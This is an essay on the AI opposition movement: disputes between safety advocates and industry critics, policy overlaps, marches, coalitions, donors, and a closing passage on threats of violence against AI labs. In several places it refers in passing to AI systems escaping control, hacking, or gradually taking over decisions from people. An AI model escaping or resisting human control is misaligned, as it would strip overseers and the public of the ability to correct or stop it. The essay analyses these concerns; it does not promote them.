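Some opponents of AI would deny that they are conflating separate complaints. AI Populists, for example, trace the harms to who holds power. According to Gage, they treat surveillance, deepfakes and job losses both as real problems and as ways to recruit people for a larger campaign against concentrated wealth.

On this view, job loss and loss of control are parts of the same process. A company can replace its workers without their consent, and it can train a more capable system without the consent of the people that system might endanger. Each replacement also weakens the people who might object later. Dockworkers can stop a port by striking, but only while the port depends on their labor. If AI eventually does most of the work in companies, government offices and armies, the public may have no way left to refuse an order, whether it comes from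 a few executives or from the systems themselves. Some of McLean's interviewees feared a similar gradual loss of influence more than a sudden takeover.

Luccioni and LaCroix insist that AI isn't one thing, yet they blame most of the damage they describe, from pollution to lost illustration work, on the same few companies and the economic system around them. A protester who writes "AI" on a sign may mean those companies, in which case the complaint is more coherent than such a broad term makes it seem.

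But harms with a common cause can still need different remedies. A government laboratory with no shareholders could lose control of a dangerous system, particularly if it was racing a foreign rival. A company under strict public supervision could build perfectly obedient software that eliminates millions of jobs. Breaking up the largest AI companies would reduce their owners' power but might leave more companies racing to build the same dangerous system. People who fear concentrated power would probably accept that risk, but those who mainly fear extinction probably wouldn't.

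### Policies that serve both concerns

A policy serves both concerns if it makes companies more careful or more open whatever the danger turns out to be.

| Policy | Effect on present harms | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory incident reports | Reveal harm to users | Reveal escapes and hacking |
| Liability for foreseeable harm | Lets victims claim compensation | Makes carelessness expensive |
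| State AI laws | Allow action if Congress does nothing | The same |
| Data center moratorium | Helps nearby residents, but not artists | Slows training, unless construction moves abroad |
| Off switch for powerful systems | Little | Could stop a system that misbehaves |
| Export controls on AI chips | Little | Limit who can train powerful models |
| Consent and payment for artists | Protects creators' income | Little |
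| Age checks on chatbots | May protect children | None |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Help readers and teachers | Little |

Luccioni and LaCroix prefer liability as a remedy, and it would apply to both the Hugging Face break-in and the deaths that families suing OpenAI attribute to ChatGPT. It works less well for the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez have tried to address the moratorium's main weakness with a bill that would restrict exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar protections, according to Converge Digest's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill Seeking Moratorium on AI Data Centers*. The Associated Press reporter Daly, in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, thought the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.

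Voters don't have to fear extinction from AI to support rules meant to prevent it. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Engagious tested six measures, including a "kill switch", incident reports, government testing and chip export controls. Its participants supported all six whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, though conservatives preferred the specific measures to "more regulation". Worrying about how AI will affect one's own life may be enough to produce support. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people who expected AI to affect them badly more strongly preferred safety-oriented rules in all three areas it covered, and that being on the left or right made little difference.

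It is easier to get people to express support in a survey than to call a senator or attend a meeting. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and existential risk the least. Safety advocates therefore have a practical reason to start with incident reports and liability, which they can defend by talking about teenagers' chatbots. They may find it harder to get people to a meeting about export controls.

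## Why many opponents of AI distrust warnings of catastrophe

Bernie Sanders's April 2026 event on the existential threat from AI dismayed some fierce critics of the industry. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), host a podcast that ridicules exaggerated claims about AI. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), they played clips of the event to Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher. Maréchal agreed with Sanders that the industry was awful but called his fear of extinction "nonsense".

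Critics like these accuse AI safety advocates of advertising AI by talking about extinction, of serving a suspect ideology and its rich donors, and of being too close to the companies they warn about.

### Does talk of extinction advertise AI?

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that depends on the hype about a technology and adds to it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI products that can't do what their makers promise, gives the example of Senator Jeff Merkley, who worried that governments could use emotion recognition software to very accurately spot dissidents in public places. His warning supported the makers' claim that the software can read emotions at all, which could encourage employers to use it on job applicants.

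This can happen without anyone lying. In *The postman always rings twice*, Horning explains that Vinsel partly blames research funding, because scholars can get money to study the speculative risks of whatever technology is new.

Bender and Hanna make a similar argument about extinction in their book *The AI Con*. According to KQED, they see AI's promoters and "doomers" (a mocking name for people who warn that AI may cause catastrophe) as two sides of the same coin. An investor who believes a promoter's claim that AI will soon run the economy, or a doomer's claim that it will soon be able to kill everyone, will conclude that AI is extremely powerful.

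Many more writers made this accusation in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic, and several AI executives warned of disaster. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who talk about extinction imply that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. *Things I Read About AI in 2026* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the novelist Arundhati Roy, who expected the warnings to help the companies' valuations when they went public. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts AI companies with cigarette makers, who decided in 1953 to respond to evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead talk about many possible future risks.

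Many people with no AI company to promote give the same warnings, which is the best reply to the claim that the warnings are marketing. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the rationalist blogger Alexander (2026), cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Alexander adds that the companies' leaders were giving these warnings before they had companies. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that the warnings had increased investment. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it both attracted investors and made more people worry about where AI was heading. They also point out that a company that frightens the public invites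 regulation.

Part of this reply is now out of date. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, saw little evidence in January 2025 that companies were steering public discussion toward future risks, but by the fall of 2026 company heads were doing so openly. The survey isn't decisive either, because academics also benefit if people think AI is important, a motive that Undark attributes to AI scientists in general. Still, a plot is very unlikely, because it would have to include people who were worried long before they had anything to sell.

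Vinsel's criticism is harder to answer because it also applies to sincere people. But a warning is criti-hype only if it exaggerates what a technology can do. Merkley's warning meets that definition only if the software can't read emotions, and a warning about extinction meets it only if AI couldn't become that dangerous.

### Ideology and donors

Timnit Gebru, the AI ethics researcher who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the beliefs behind advanced AI. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, they coined "TESCREAL" in 2023 from the initials of seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism is an especially optimistic form of transhumanism. Singularitarians expect machines smarter than people to transform the world, and cosmists hope to spread intelligence through space. Longtermists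 consider it a moral priority to protect people who may live in the far future.

Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas motivate much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of what people can. They trace the ideas to the Anglo-American eugenics movement, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. In their view, the movement's racism and other prejudices persist among people building AGI, who use words like "safety" to avoid accountability.

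Critics also object to how longtermists compare harms. Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* traces the early interest in extinction to expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it is. Bender mocks longtermists for counting 10⁵⁸ people who might one day live. If that number were right, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would save 10⁴⁶ lives on average, about 10³⁶ times the number of people alive now, and would therefore outweigh any present injustice. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes a related complaint from Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal. She thinks some arguments about existential risk imply that a danger matters only once it threatens the most privileged people, although low-wage workers are already suffering.

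Some opponents also distrust the warnings because of who funds AI safety. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, grew out of the philanthropy of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Maréchal complains that effective altruists are putting money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks, which gives people in Washington a reason to agree with them. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who supported effective altruism, damaged the reputation of such donors by committing fraud. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* used his case to urge "relentless skepticism" toward people who claim to improve society while advancing their business.

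The origins of a belief don't determine whether it is true, though, and people can fear extinction without caring about the far future. A 1% chance of AI killing everyone alive today would mean about 80 million expected deaths. Steve Bannon, who is not a longtermist, has signed a safety appeal.

"TESCREAL" also groups investors who are racing to build AGI with campaigners who want to ban it. The two camps share a history but want opposite policies. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to abandon all-purpose systems and build software for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety procedures. Although Gebru and Torres would probably dislike the comparison, the halt that MIRI seeks would have a similar effect.

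The complaint about donors is stronger. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) argues that it would be odd for nonprofits seeking money to choose such an obscure subject. That was a good answer when hardly anyone funded the subject, but Coefficient Giving alone has now spent more than half a billion dollars on it. A researcher who concludes that the risk is small may find it harder to get the next grant. This is a good reason to want more varied funding and independent research, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

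### Ties to the AI companies

People who feared advanced AI helped create the companies that are building it. Nick Bostrom's warnings partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, and former OpenAI employees worried about safety founded Anthropic. Safety researcher Daniel Filan, quoted in Transformer, compared this to people very concerned about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. Richard Ngo, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, said that outsiders can't easily trust the field's stated motives when they lead to the same results as deliberately seeking power.

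Critics outside the field are harsher. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. Like Luccioni and LaCroix, Maréchal objects that talk of runaway AI lets its makers avoid responsibility. She says nobody discussing nuclear weapons imagines that the bombs make the decisions. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, similarly thinks that if software escapes and does damage, the company should face prosecution.

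People who join these companies often reply that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so careful people should build it first. This isn't very convincing, because each new company gives the others a reason to hurry. A better reply is that many safety advocates oppose the companies. On March 21, 2026, about 200 people protested in San Francisco, with speeches outside Anthropic's headquarters, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Earlier safety protests in the United States had attracted about 25 people. The main organizer, Michaël Trazzi, wanted to reach employees who had joined Anthropic because they believed it would develop AI responsibly.

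Insiders can also reveal things that nobody else knows. Swoboda and colleagues mention OpenAI whistleblowers who complained to the US financial regulator in 2024 that the company's agreements stopped employees from warning the authorities about safety risks. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Roy suggests that the industry's "oligarchs" worry less about Hinton and Coxon than about Whittaker and Gebru, who made much more specific accusations. Even if she is right, Hinton's warnings could still be true.

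The charge about company ties is largely accurate. These ties are a reason not to let AI companies write their own rules, and most safety advocates already want outside rules. People can reasonably doubt the judgment of executives who founded AI companies out of concern about AI, but that doubt doesn't show that the danger is unreal.

### Useless or too powerful?

These charges stem from a disagreement about what AI can do. Some opponents think it doesn't work, while safety advocates fear it is too capable. Bender calls language models "synthetic text extruding machines" and thinks nobody will ever build a superintelligence. In a well-known 2021 paper, Bender, Gebru and two colleagues compared a language model to a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together according to statistical patterns, without reference to their meaning. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous”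 consequences* describes AGI as little more than a "sci-fi dream" of technology executives.

Not every skeptic goes so far. The scientist Gary Marcus has long complained that language models are unreliable. One of his examples, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, is that they sometimes make illegal chess moves. But according to Disconnect, he believes someone will eventually build a superintelligence.

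This disagreement affects what opponents of AI should do. If AI is useless, they should expose it as a fraud, and anyone who calls it dangerous is helping to sell it. If AI is powerful, people who ridicule it are reassuring a public that ought to be worried.

Brian Merchant, a historian of the Luddites, told Understanding AI that Sanders's comments on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Merchant said many people in the labor movement see AI as the latest form of automation and surveillance, which managers already use to replace workers and make jobs worse.

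AI can threaten people's jobs without doing them well. Suppose a publisher dismisses ten translators, then rehires three of them at half pay to correct a program's mistakes. The publisher has cut its spending on translators by 85%, even if the translations are worse. A translator can therefore reasonably say both that AI is bad at her job and that it threatens her job. She may also resent a senator who describes the program that replaced her as a future superintelligence.

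Unreliable software can be dangerous too. Bender describes AI agents as text generators that people have connected to other programs, so that they take random actions in the world. If she is right, nobody should connect one to a power grid. Someone who fears superintelligence would agree, but for a different reason, and would probably disagree with her about whether to fear next year's model more than the current one.

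### Did rising capabilities change the critics' minds?

In May 2026, Bender and Hanna played a clip in which the AI researcher David Krueger said that the leading companies were using AI to write almost all of their code. Hanna called this "bullshit". She also dismissed SWE-bench, a coding test on which scores had risen from 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%, because she thought such tests were a poor measure of real work. Bender suspected that the answers were in the training data. These doubts about the benchmark are reasonable, but AI does now write most of the leading companies' code.

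AI has also solved problems that nobody had solved before. In September an OpenAI model, building on the work of human mathematicians, solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the solution was 166 pages long and took at least $15 million of computing. AI then proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, one of the results that have left mathematicians fascinated and uneasy, according to *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026). Neither proof could have been in the training data, so it is no longer plausible that AI simply doesn't work.

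Some doubters changed their minds. Aaronson, a computer scientist, wrote that he had been wrong, and Eliezer Yudkowsky right, about the greatest challenge facing civilization. He admitted that warnings of AI doom sound like an apocalyptic religion, but said that people now needed to believe nothing more than "the front-page news". He was tired of skeptics who met each new AI achievement by claiming that no one had ever doubted it was possible.

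Prominent critics who went from calling AI useless to fearing that it will escape control are hard to find. Aaronson had doubted the risk, but he wasn't an opponent of AI, so he isn't evidence that the industry's critics are coming to accept it. Sanders is a better example because he was a critic of billionaires who came to fear extinction too, though he doesn't seem to have thought that AI was useless.

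Others held their position but defended it differently. Margaret Mitchell, one of Bender's co-authors on the 2021 paper, wrote in 2026 that ChatGPT and Claude had never been stochastic parrots, according to Salvaggio. She now stresses that models learn from descriptions of experiences they haven't had, so a chatbot can write about how much it loves camping. Bender compares model output to papier-mâché made of training data and shaped partly by later training and the user's request. Neither description rules out any ability, so no new achievement could disprove it, and a model that fits both might still be able to break into a bank's computers.

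Bender and Hanna were still ridiculing "superhuman AI" in the September 8 episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026). The episode notes link to a statement by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and accuse OpenAI of trying to take credit for his work. The dispute matters for judging OpenAI's honesty, but even a model that needed human help with the Navier–Stokes problem is very capable.

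Safety advocates can be stubborn too. Many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing in 2025, but the experts in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* mostly treated this as a distraction. AI's achievements in 2026 support their view that it would keep improving quickly, though proving theorems doesn't show that a system will escape human control. In December 2026 Salvaggio still described the past year as one of "rogue AI that wasn't" and saw AI mainly as a tool for concentrating power. That objection holds even if AI works well, since better AI could give its owners more power.

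## Alliances between AI safety groups and other opponents of AI

Some AI safety groups have tried to work with other opponents of AI, even though many of those opponents distrust the AI safety field. These groups seek allies because few people will march against a future superintelligence, while far more already resent what AI is doing to their work or their town. People in the field disagree sharply about whether to build a mass movement out of that resentment.

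### The argument against a mass movement

Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, makes the fullest case against such alliances. Leicht begins by arguing that a safety movement would have to recruit people who worry about jobs, inequality or the environment, because arguments about losing control of AI are complicated and years of publicity haven't turned them into a popular cause. Organizers would then need a simple message and a few specific demands to hold these people together.

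Specific demands go out of date, and Leicht thinks nobody yet knows much about which safety policies will prove useful, because the answer changes with the technology. If campaigners had built a movement around a pause at GPT-4's level, or around rules for models trained with roughly 10²⁵ computing operations, they would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. A few lobbyists can change their position quickly, but people who have marched for something often see a change as betrayal. Leicht's example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different complaints behind one policy. After the referendum, the UK Independence Party couldn't rally them behind other causes.

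Members also couldn't tell whether they were winning, because a fall in the risk of extinction isn't visible. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to speed limits without seeming to abandon their cause. Some apparent victories for AI safety might even do harm. If companies stopped releasing their most advanced models and used them only internally, protesters might celebrate while the danger grew unseen.

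Leicht expects such a movement to drift toward whatever brought its members in, such as anger at corporations or concern about discrimination. Politicians could then satisfy a general wish for AI regulation with rules that do nothing about catastrophic risk.

He also fears that safety advocates could lose the support they already have. He thinks senators rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 because they believed the opposition to it was genuine. A senator doesn't care much about the votes of 5,000 anti-AI activists, but those activists may be a sign of what many other voters feel. If safety donors turn out to have recruited them, the senator can dismiss them as astroturfing, a paid or organized campaign presented as spontaneous public feeling, and might then dismiss everyone else who calls about AI. Badly behaved protesters could also embarrass the field's experts, especially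 if the same donors fund both.

The moratorium fight fits Leicht's argument poorly, because organized safety activists took part in it. PauseAI says its volunteers contacted their senators about the moratorium. Leicht answers that their contribution was tiny beside Steve Bannon's, so the campaign's opponents could not use it against the campaign. He may be right, but then the damage from such alliances depends on how large and visible the safety groups' role is.

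The British example is also awkward for Leicht's argument, since the Leave campaign won. A movement with one large goal doesn't need to remain useful after achieving it. Leicht replies that AI safety has no goal as ambitious as leaving the European Union, only modest requests such as transparency rules. This is true of much of the field but not of MIRI or PauseAI, which want to stop the building of more powerful systems. That demand also contains no technical threshold that could become outdated. But many safety advocates oppose a halt, and a movement that demanded one would be of little use to them.

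### The argument for numbers

Alex McCoy, who leads coalition-building on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI whether or not safety advocates take part, and that the organized groups that turn up will shape the law. If safety advocates stay away, McCoy warned, their concerns "will be left out". They can't match the industry's money, so they need allies who have votes or can put pressure on companies as workers and customers. McCoy would start with the people AI has already hurt, because they will fight hardest.

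John Sherman made a similar case. He worked in television and video production in Baltimore and knew nothing about AI until he read Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME*. Extinction is his main worry, but he wants to draw people in by "side roads", through their other concerns about AI. Transformer illustrates this with an Ohio family. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a data center is going up behind the local school, a teenage child spends hours on ChatGPT, and a daughter at college is thinking of leaving to work in construction. Sherman would invite all of them, whatever their reason for coming. He thinks people need to hear that they can make a difference more than they need to be convinced that superintelligence is bad.

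Leicht and Sherman could both be right about this family. The father might come to a meeting because of the data center and learn there about the risk of losing control of AI, but he might stop coming once the company builds somewhere else.

The essay *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* draws on the defeat of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks that covered only very large or expensive models. The bill would have required developers to publish safety plans, undergo yearly outside audits, protect whistleblowers and be able to shut a model down in an emergency. The leading AI companies still fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The essay concludes that safety advocates gain nothing by asking for little. But SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, had supported the bill, so a well-known ally from outside the field wasn't enough to prevent the veto either.

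By late 2026, some of the field's older institutions had moved toward McCoy's position. In November, 80,000 Hours, which has long advised talented people on high-impact careers, published a list of projects for "millions" of ordinary people. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that large majorities already want more careful development but don't yet consider the issue very important. Expert advice to governments does little to raise the issue's salience.

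### The London march

On February 28, 2026, PauseAI marched through London with a group called Pull the Plug. Frieda Lurken, who helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, had set up Pull the Plug a few months earlier. The group wants citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public hear evidence and debate a question, to make legally binding decisions about how AI develops.

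Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* estimates that 300 people were at the march at its peak. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion meeting afterward. A volunteer's account, Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), reports "thousands", far more than the other counts. Even 300 was many more than the few dozen who had come to a PauseAI protest the previous summer.

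The march brought different opponents of AI together. An illustrator had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". A musician wanted a licensing system that would allow only legitimate uses. Many marchers mentioned data centers and water, and Global Action Plan, which was coordinating data center protests that weekend, supported the march. A man with a master's degree in computational intelligence was worried about extinction. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, gave a speech about corporate power that hardly touched on AI. The people Transformer's reporter asked about that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon hadn't been following it, so the organizers had reached well beyond the usual crowd.

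PauseAI and the coalition put different demands first. PauseAI (2026) opened its press release with a call for AI companies' chief executives to publicly support a pause. In its statement to the British government, published two days later, the coalition asked first for citizens' assemblies, then for stronger safeguards and a global pause on frontier research, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026).

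These demands could conflict if the government granted either of them. The coalition wanted ministers to carry out whatever an assembly decided, and an assembly might decide against a pause. PauseAI would then have helped give legal force to the policy it exists to prevent. Pull the Plug could accept that result much more easily, because it mainly wants the public to have a say.

The alliance also had smaller strains. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, an attendee's account, estimates that half the placards carried PauseAI's messages and a third carried Pull the Plug's. Some of the homemade placards were obscene. Afterward, PauseAI's British supporters argued at length about whether chanting against "techbros" had been wise, since the word could put off the engineers they hoped to persuade.

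PauseAI's volunteers also kept organizing around their own issue. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes Laiba Rehman, who suspended her astrophysics degree because she thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. She helped arrange an emergency protest after the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic with a public warning.

### Stop the AI Race

On March 21, three weeks after the London march, the organizers of Stop the AI Race tried the opposite approach in San Francisco. Everyone who marched supported a single demand, that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other lab did the same. The marchers went from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

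The demand for a joint pause was meant to take away an excuse. Chief executives can say that stopping alone would only let a competitor win, but this doesn't explain a refusal to stop together. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said in January that he was open to such a pause. Stop the AI Race had asked for that at a protest in September 2025, and PauseAI also counted his answer as a success. It's unclear whether protesters influenced him, and the promise committed him to little, since it would bind him only after all his rivals had made it too.

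About 200 people came to the San Francisco march for an AI pause. The event page lists 189, while Campbell (2026) reported "dozens" in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*. According to Transformer, the marchers were mostly men and nearly all white, and many of their signs made sense only to people who followed the industry. An AI-generated picture of the event showed a dense crowd and a banner that read "SAVE OUR JOBS", suggesting an alliance with workers that the real march did not have.

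Still, a narrow demand can attract people whom a broad one would put off. The writer Sloan (2026) joined when the group marched again in July because its demand was so precise, and says in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that a march about "AI BAD" would have been a reason to stay home. The mixed coalition's march in London drew perhaps 100 more people than the single-demand march in San Francisco, but London is a much larger city, so the comparison doesn't show which approach recruits better.

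### Statements and coalitions

It is easier to get people to sign a statement than to join a march. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Safety advocates supplied the demand, and the others could sign without agreeing on copyright, electricity prices or anything else.

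The next big appeal, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), was published in March. It had a wider range of organizations behind it and a vaguer theme, keeping humans "in charge" of AI. Its endorsers included the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America, along with PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute. A teacher might take "in charge" to mean that software shouldn't grade essays, while a safety researcher would think of an AI system that resists being switched off. Both could support the declaration, but a legislator couldn't tell from the phrase which of them to help.

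The Future of Life Institute also sponsored the Pro-Human Assembly, in which Senator Bernie Sanders and Bannon both took part. The conservative essayist Daniel Greenfield still attacked the event, though organizers might have hoped that two such different guests would protect it from partisan attack.

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition with Frank McCourt of Project Liberty and others. The coalition has more than 50 member organizations on four continents. One of its projects is to design an AI system that is "safe, open, and fair". People who want to stop AI development until it is safe could object to this project. The system's openness is a further problem, because some safety advocates fear freely downloadable models more than anything else.

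The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, has used everyday complaints about AI to gather support for its own demand, "a global slowdown through international agreements". Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* covers scams, deepfakes, children, and artists who have to compete with "copies of themselves". Visitors can then sign a single statement calling for the slowdown. Online creators promote the statement, and the campaign says they have more than 300 million subscribers combined. The center has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. This approach is similar to the one Sherman recommends, although the statement makes no demand on copyright for the artists who sign it.

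The center hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, when clips emerged of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the words. The center had hired him for his ability to talk to people who aren't experts, but it depends on its standing with experts and found that it couldn't keep someone who spoke the way he did.

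Humans First, which grew out of the Center for AI Safety, departs further from the field's usual style. It claims to represent President Trump's base but also employs McCoy to organize the left. McCoy wants to lead with complaints about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He calls these "symptoms" of an underlying problem, which is that unaccountable billionaires are gathering enormous power. People on the left and right can agree on that, but it would be harder to get them to agree on what to do about it.

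### Sanders, MIRI and a primary in North Carolina

In February 2026 Sanders visited MIRI's offices in Berkeley to meet Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The two had recently published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. In March Soares spoke at the March 21 protest and Sanders announced his data center bill. Sanders held his event on the existential threat from AI in April.

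The order of events suggests that the meeting had some effect, but Sanders may have asked for the meeting because he was already worried. MIRI gained an audience it could not have reached alone, but it had to accept an ally who put other complaints about AI ahead of the risk of extinction.

Sanders's interest in the risk of human extinction from AI didn't make him an ally of everyone in AI safety. North Carolina held its Democratic primary for a House seat around Durham in March, a few weeks after he met Yudkowsky and Soares. Sanders supported Nida Allam, a progressive county commissioner, against the incumbent, Valerie Foushee. Jobs and Democracy, a super PAC whose stated purpose is AI safety, spent money to help Foushee, who won narrowly.

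Jobs and Democracy is the Democratic arm of the Public First network, whose nonprofit received $40 million from Anthropic, as Gage reports. Safety advocates who want binding rules for frontier developers see Anthropic as the most responsible company in a dangerous industry, but the AI Populists object to its donation as AI money, which Guardrails Alliance, one of their super PACs, wants to make "politically toxic". Trackers of campaign spending label both kinds of group "pro-safety". Gage warns that this label hides the difference between them, and in Durham they were on opposite sides of the same election.

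MIRI wasn't behind the spending for Foushee, so Sanders didn't fall out with the people he had met in Berkeley. But a progressive in North Carolina who had just heard that AI safety was Sanders's cause could see AI safety money being spent against Sanders's candidate. That voter had little reason to know that the Berkeley researchers and the recipients of Anthropic's money want quite different things.

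### Who pays for the grassroots groups

The protest groups have hardly any money compared with the $40 million from Anthropic. PauseAI puts its funding since 2023 at about $600,000. Coefficient Giving has directed almost 900 times as much to AI risk since 2016. PauseAI's known backers include the Future of Life Institute, whose grant let PauseAI advertise four paid jobs. A reader commenting on one of PauseAI's earlier requests for donations asked how it was telling its volunteers that the money would last only until October.

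The groups are small by their own account. When PauseAI announced the grant, it had just over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. It has since claimed thousands of supporters in more than 15 countries, but a supporter may have done no more than join a mailing list. PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own leaders, so these figures don't describe the American movement. About 60 volunteers attended PauseAI UK's first conference, in June 2025.

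The best recent overview is the roundup in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), published on November 25. Most of the groups wrote their own summaries, and nobody independently verified them. Gates considers grassroots work perhaps the most underfunded part of AI safety relative to its urgency, and says that groups short of money become too cautious to act when they have the chance. Gates founded one such group and isn't a neutral judge, but the gap between $600,000 and $40 million makes the complaint believable.

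That group, Humans in Control, started in January 2026 and wants to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 election. It is looking for volunteers among students, parents and people in small cities and rural areas, and it too is asking for donations. Its principles, which range from everyday complaints to catastrophe, are that AI should help people and not replace them, that companies should be responsible for harm, and that nobody should build AI that people can't control.

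Local coalitions can look bigger than they are. The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition includes an effective altruism chapter, the University of Pittsburgh's Democrats and two unions with about 1,000 members each. But workers join a union for its contracts, and most of those 2,000 people may never attend a meeting about an AI treaty. The coalition's founder had organized for other causes and already knew people outside the AI safety field, which is probably how a new group was able to recruit unions.

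Leicht's warning about astroturfing matters here because the same few donors appear repeatedly. The Future of Life Institute funds PauseAI, signed the same declaration and sponsored the assembly at which Sanders and Bannon appeared. A hostile reporter could present this as one organization pretending to be many. But astroturfing depends on hiding who is behind a campaign, and PauseAI announced its grant publicly. The sums are also too small to have paid for a large turnout.

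### When alliances have held

The most successful alliance so far fought the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Its members wanted the same result from a single vote, and they didn't have to agree on which laws states should pass. A conservative could defend a state's law on children and chatbots while a safety advocate defended rules for frontier developers. They would have had to agree on which rules to include if they were writing a new federal law together.

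A positive demand can also hold people together if everyone accepts it before joining. Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement can include very different groups because they all want to slow and reverse global heating. AI's opponents have no equivalent goal. PauseAI US tries to create one by welcoming people with any worry about AI as long as they support its proposed solutions. In *Memo*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) proposes a stricter version, a group called Firebell whose members would all endorse a single statement that AI is a dire threat and an emergency. She hopes this will limit the drift Leicht predicts, though it will also exclude most of the people Sherman wants to reach.

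Partners have cooperated more easily when each could keep its own name and purpose. Leicht recommends separate organizations for young people, workers or artists, each speaking for its own members. He gives the example of Encode, a youth group that has made progress by working on laws against child sexual abuse material. If one organization embarrasses itself, the others don't have to answer for it. Pull the Plug and PauseAI worked roughly this way in London, where each brought its own placards and demands.

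Alliances are harder to maintain in elections than on marches, because allies can march together with different demands but have to choose one candidate. A shared fear of AI couldn't settle the choice between Foushee and Allam, because Sanders and the safety donors had other reasons to prefer different Democrats. They also had no agreement to stay out of each other's races.

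## Violence, and the campaign to discredit AI safety advocates

A few opponents of AI have turned to threats or violence. Stop AI, a group in Oakland, California, wants to ban artificial general intelligence and had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In late 2025, the group feared that one of its own founders would attack OpenAI. The founder had quarreled with the other leaders, and one of them says the founder punched him. Stop AI expelled the founder, who disappeared days later. The group warned OpenAI and the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack took place, and the founder was still missing in July 2026.

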